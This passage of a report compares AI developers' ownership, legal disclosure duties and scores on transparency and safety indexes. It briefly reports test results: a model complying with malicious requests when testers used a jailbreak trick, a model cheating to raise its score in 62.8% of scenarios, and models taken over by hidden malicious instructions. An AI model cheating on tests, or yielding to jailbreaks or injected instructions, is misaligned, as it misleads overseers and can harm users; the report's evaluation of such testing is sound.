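Delaware sets no minimum stake for such a lawsuit. Texas also limits the right to inspect records to shareholders who have owned their shares for at least six months or hold at least 5%. Since 2025, it has generally excluded emails and text messages from the records they can inspect.

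SpaceX's bylaws also send Rule 10b-5 claims to individual arbitration. Adam Moskowitz, a class-action lawyer, told Fortune (2026) that companies overwhelmingly win under mandatory arbitration and that investors lose the right to appeal. Lawyers like him earn money from the lawsuits that arbitration replaces, but the loss of appeals also matters to outsiders because appeal courts publish their reasons.

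### China, Hong Kong and France

DeepSeek is a private Chinese company whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded the hedge fund High-Flyer. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Mistral is a private French company. The table shows what each country's rules let outsiders see.

| Developer | Ownership | Accounts | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Registered shareholders | A yearly filing, from which the company may withhold revenue, profit and assets | Whether a public service is registered, but not its security assessment |
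| Zhipu and MiniMax | Anyone with 5% or more of the voting shares | Audited yearly accounts and half-year results | Same as DeepSeek, plus news likely to move the share price |
| Mistral | Directors and articles of association; the register of ultimate owners is open only to people with a legitimate interest | Yearly accounts | Summaries of its safety framework and model reports, where the EU code requires them |

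In early 2025, journalists used Chinese company records to estimate that Liang controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. These records are much less useful for checking the company's spending. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million and said this excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated the figure as the model's full cost. Without published accounts, outsiders can't confirm the cost of the final run or the total.

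Outsiders can check DeepSeek's models more easily than its finances, because anyone can download the models. In September 2025, a US government testing centre reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Readers might doubt the centre's neutrality because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American industry, but another laboratory can run the same tests on the same model without DeepSeek's permission. DeepSeek's researchers also submitted a paper on their R1 model to *Nature* and added details about the model's safety after reviewers commented.

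Companies listed in Hong Kong must publish inside information, meaning specific facts likely to affect the share price significantly, as soon as reasonably practicable, though they may delay if the information is a trade secret and stays confidential. American law has no such general duty. The Hong Kong rule could cover more safety failures at a small developer than at a giant group, because the same loss is more likely to affect a small company's share price. A safety failure that cost Zhipu $5 million would equal more than a tenth of its 2024 revenue, which was about 312 million yuan ($43 million), whereas Alphabet took in $5 million of revenue about every eight minutes that year.

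Investors have weaker means of enforcement in Hong Kong because it has no American-style class actions, although its securities regulator can ask a court to order compensation. Hong Kong also expects companies to report what share of their products they recalled for health or safety reasons, or to explain why they don't. That figure is useful for toys but has no clear meaning for an AI model that the developer updates every few weeks.

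Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice, so the European AI Office may receive detailed reports about the company's most powerful models. But the *AI Safety Index* found no published safety framework at Mistral and gave it the lowest score of any company reviewed. Regulators could therefore know much more about Mistral than the public does.

### Two indexes of AI developers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used to train a model or publishes a policy for protecting whistleblowers. Two researchers scored each item separately, agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then reply, which raised their scores by an average of nearly ten points. Exame still treated this edition as current in October 2026 (*Transparência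 das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

The *AI Safety Index* covers safety more directly. For its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June. Seven experts then graded nine companies in six areas, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. Grades run from 0 to 4.3, and the overall score is the average of the six area grades.

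| Company | Ownership on 3 June 2026 | Transparency, 2024 to 2025 | Safety, Winter 2025 to Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Private public benefit corporation with a trust | 51 to 46 | C+ to C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Private public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | 49 to 35 | C+ to C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a listed group | 47 to 41 (Google) | C to C (2.01) |
| Meta | Listed, founder control | 60 to 31 | D to D+ (1.32) |
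| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Listed in Hong Kong | Not scored | D to D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Part of a listed group | First scored in 2025: 26 | D- to D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, not yet listed | First scored in 2025: 14 | D to F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Private, founder control | First scored in 2025: 32 | D to F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Private, outside investors | 55 to 18 | New: F (0.33) |

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average transparency score fell from 58 to 41, but the researchers had replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. They had also made several indicators stricter, so companies could lose points without becoming more secretive. Some of the decline did reflect less disclosure. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.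 The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%.

### Whether ownership explains the scores

The two public benefit corporations have the highest safety scores in the *AI Safety Index*, followed by the four listed companies or parts of listed groups, and then the three others. But the index gives credit for a legal structure that puts safety ahead of profit, so its overall grade partly measures that structure and can't independently show whether such structures lead to safer conduct.

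The grades also depend on what companies choose to tell the graders. The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's survey hold the top five places, and answering is itself one of the indicators. Similarly, the seven companies that prepared their own reports for the transparency index average 54, compared with 25 for the six that did not. Preparing a report may help a company earn points, or open companies may be more willing to prepare one. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

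The transparency index includes five listed companies, which average 46, and eight private ones, which average 37. With so few companies, a single one can reverse the result. Without IBM, a listed company that scored 95, the listed average drops to 34, and private companies appear more open.

Other differences between the companies could explain the scores at least as well. The four that sell mainly to businesses average 68 on the transparency index, compared with 29 for the rest, perhaps because business customers ask more questions before they buy. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, but both are also American and were founded with safety as part of their stated missions. Nine companies are too few to separate these influences.

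Researchers could learn more by following a company as its ownership changes. Zhipu's safety grade fell after it listed. xAI's fell after it joined SpaceX, and for the first time it failed to answer the survey. Those are only two cases, and the panel of experts and some of the indicators changed between editions. The Summer 2026 evidence ends on 3 June, before SpaceX listed later that month. Ownership has so far made little visible difference to whether companies keep their promises. The reviewers found that four companies under different forms of control had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally: Anthropic (a trust), OpenAI (a nonprofit), Google DeepMind (a listed parent) and Meta (its founder).

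Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies disclose. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 sets of tests from the AI safety company Gray Swan. In one set of scenarios, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated to get a better score 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden malicious instructions, which took control of it within 15 attacks only 2.3% of the time. Ownership can't explain such a wide range of results, because both Gemini models come from the same company. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee, so the results would be more convincing if an unconnected laboratory repeated them.
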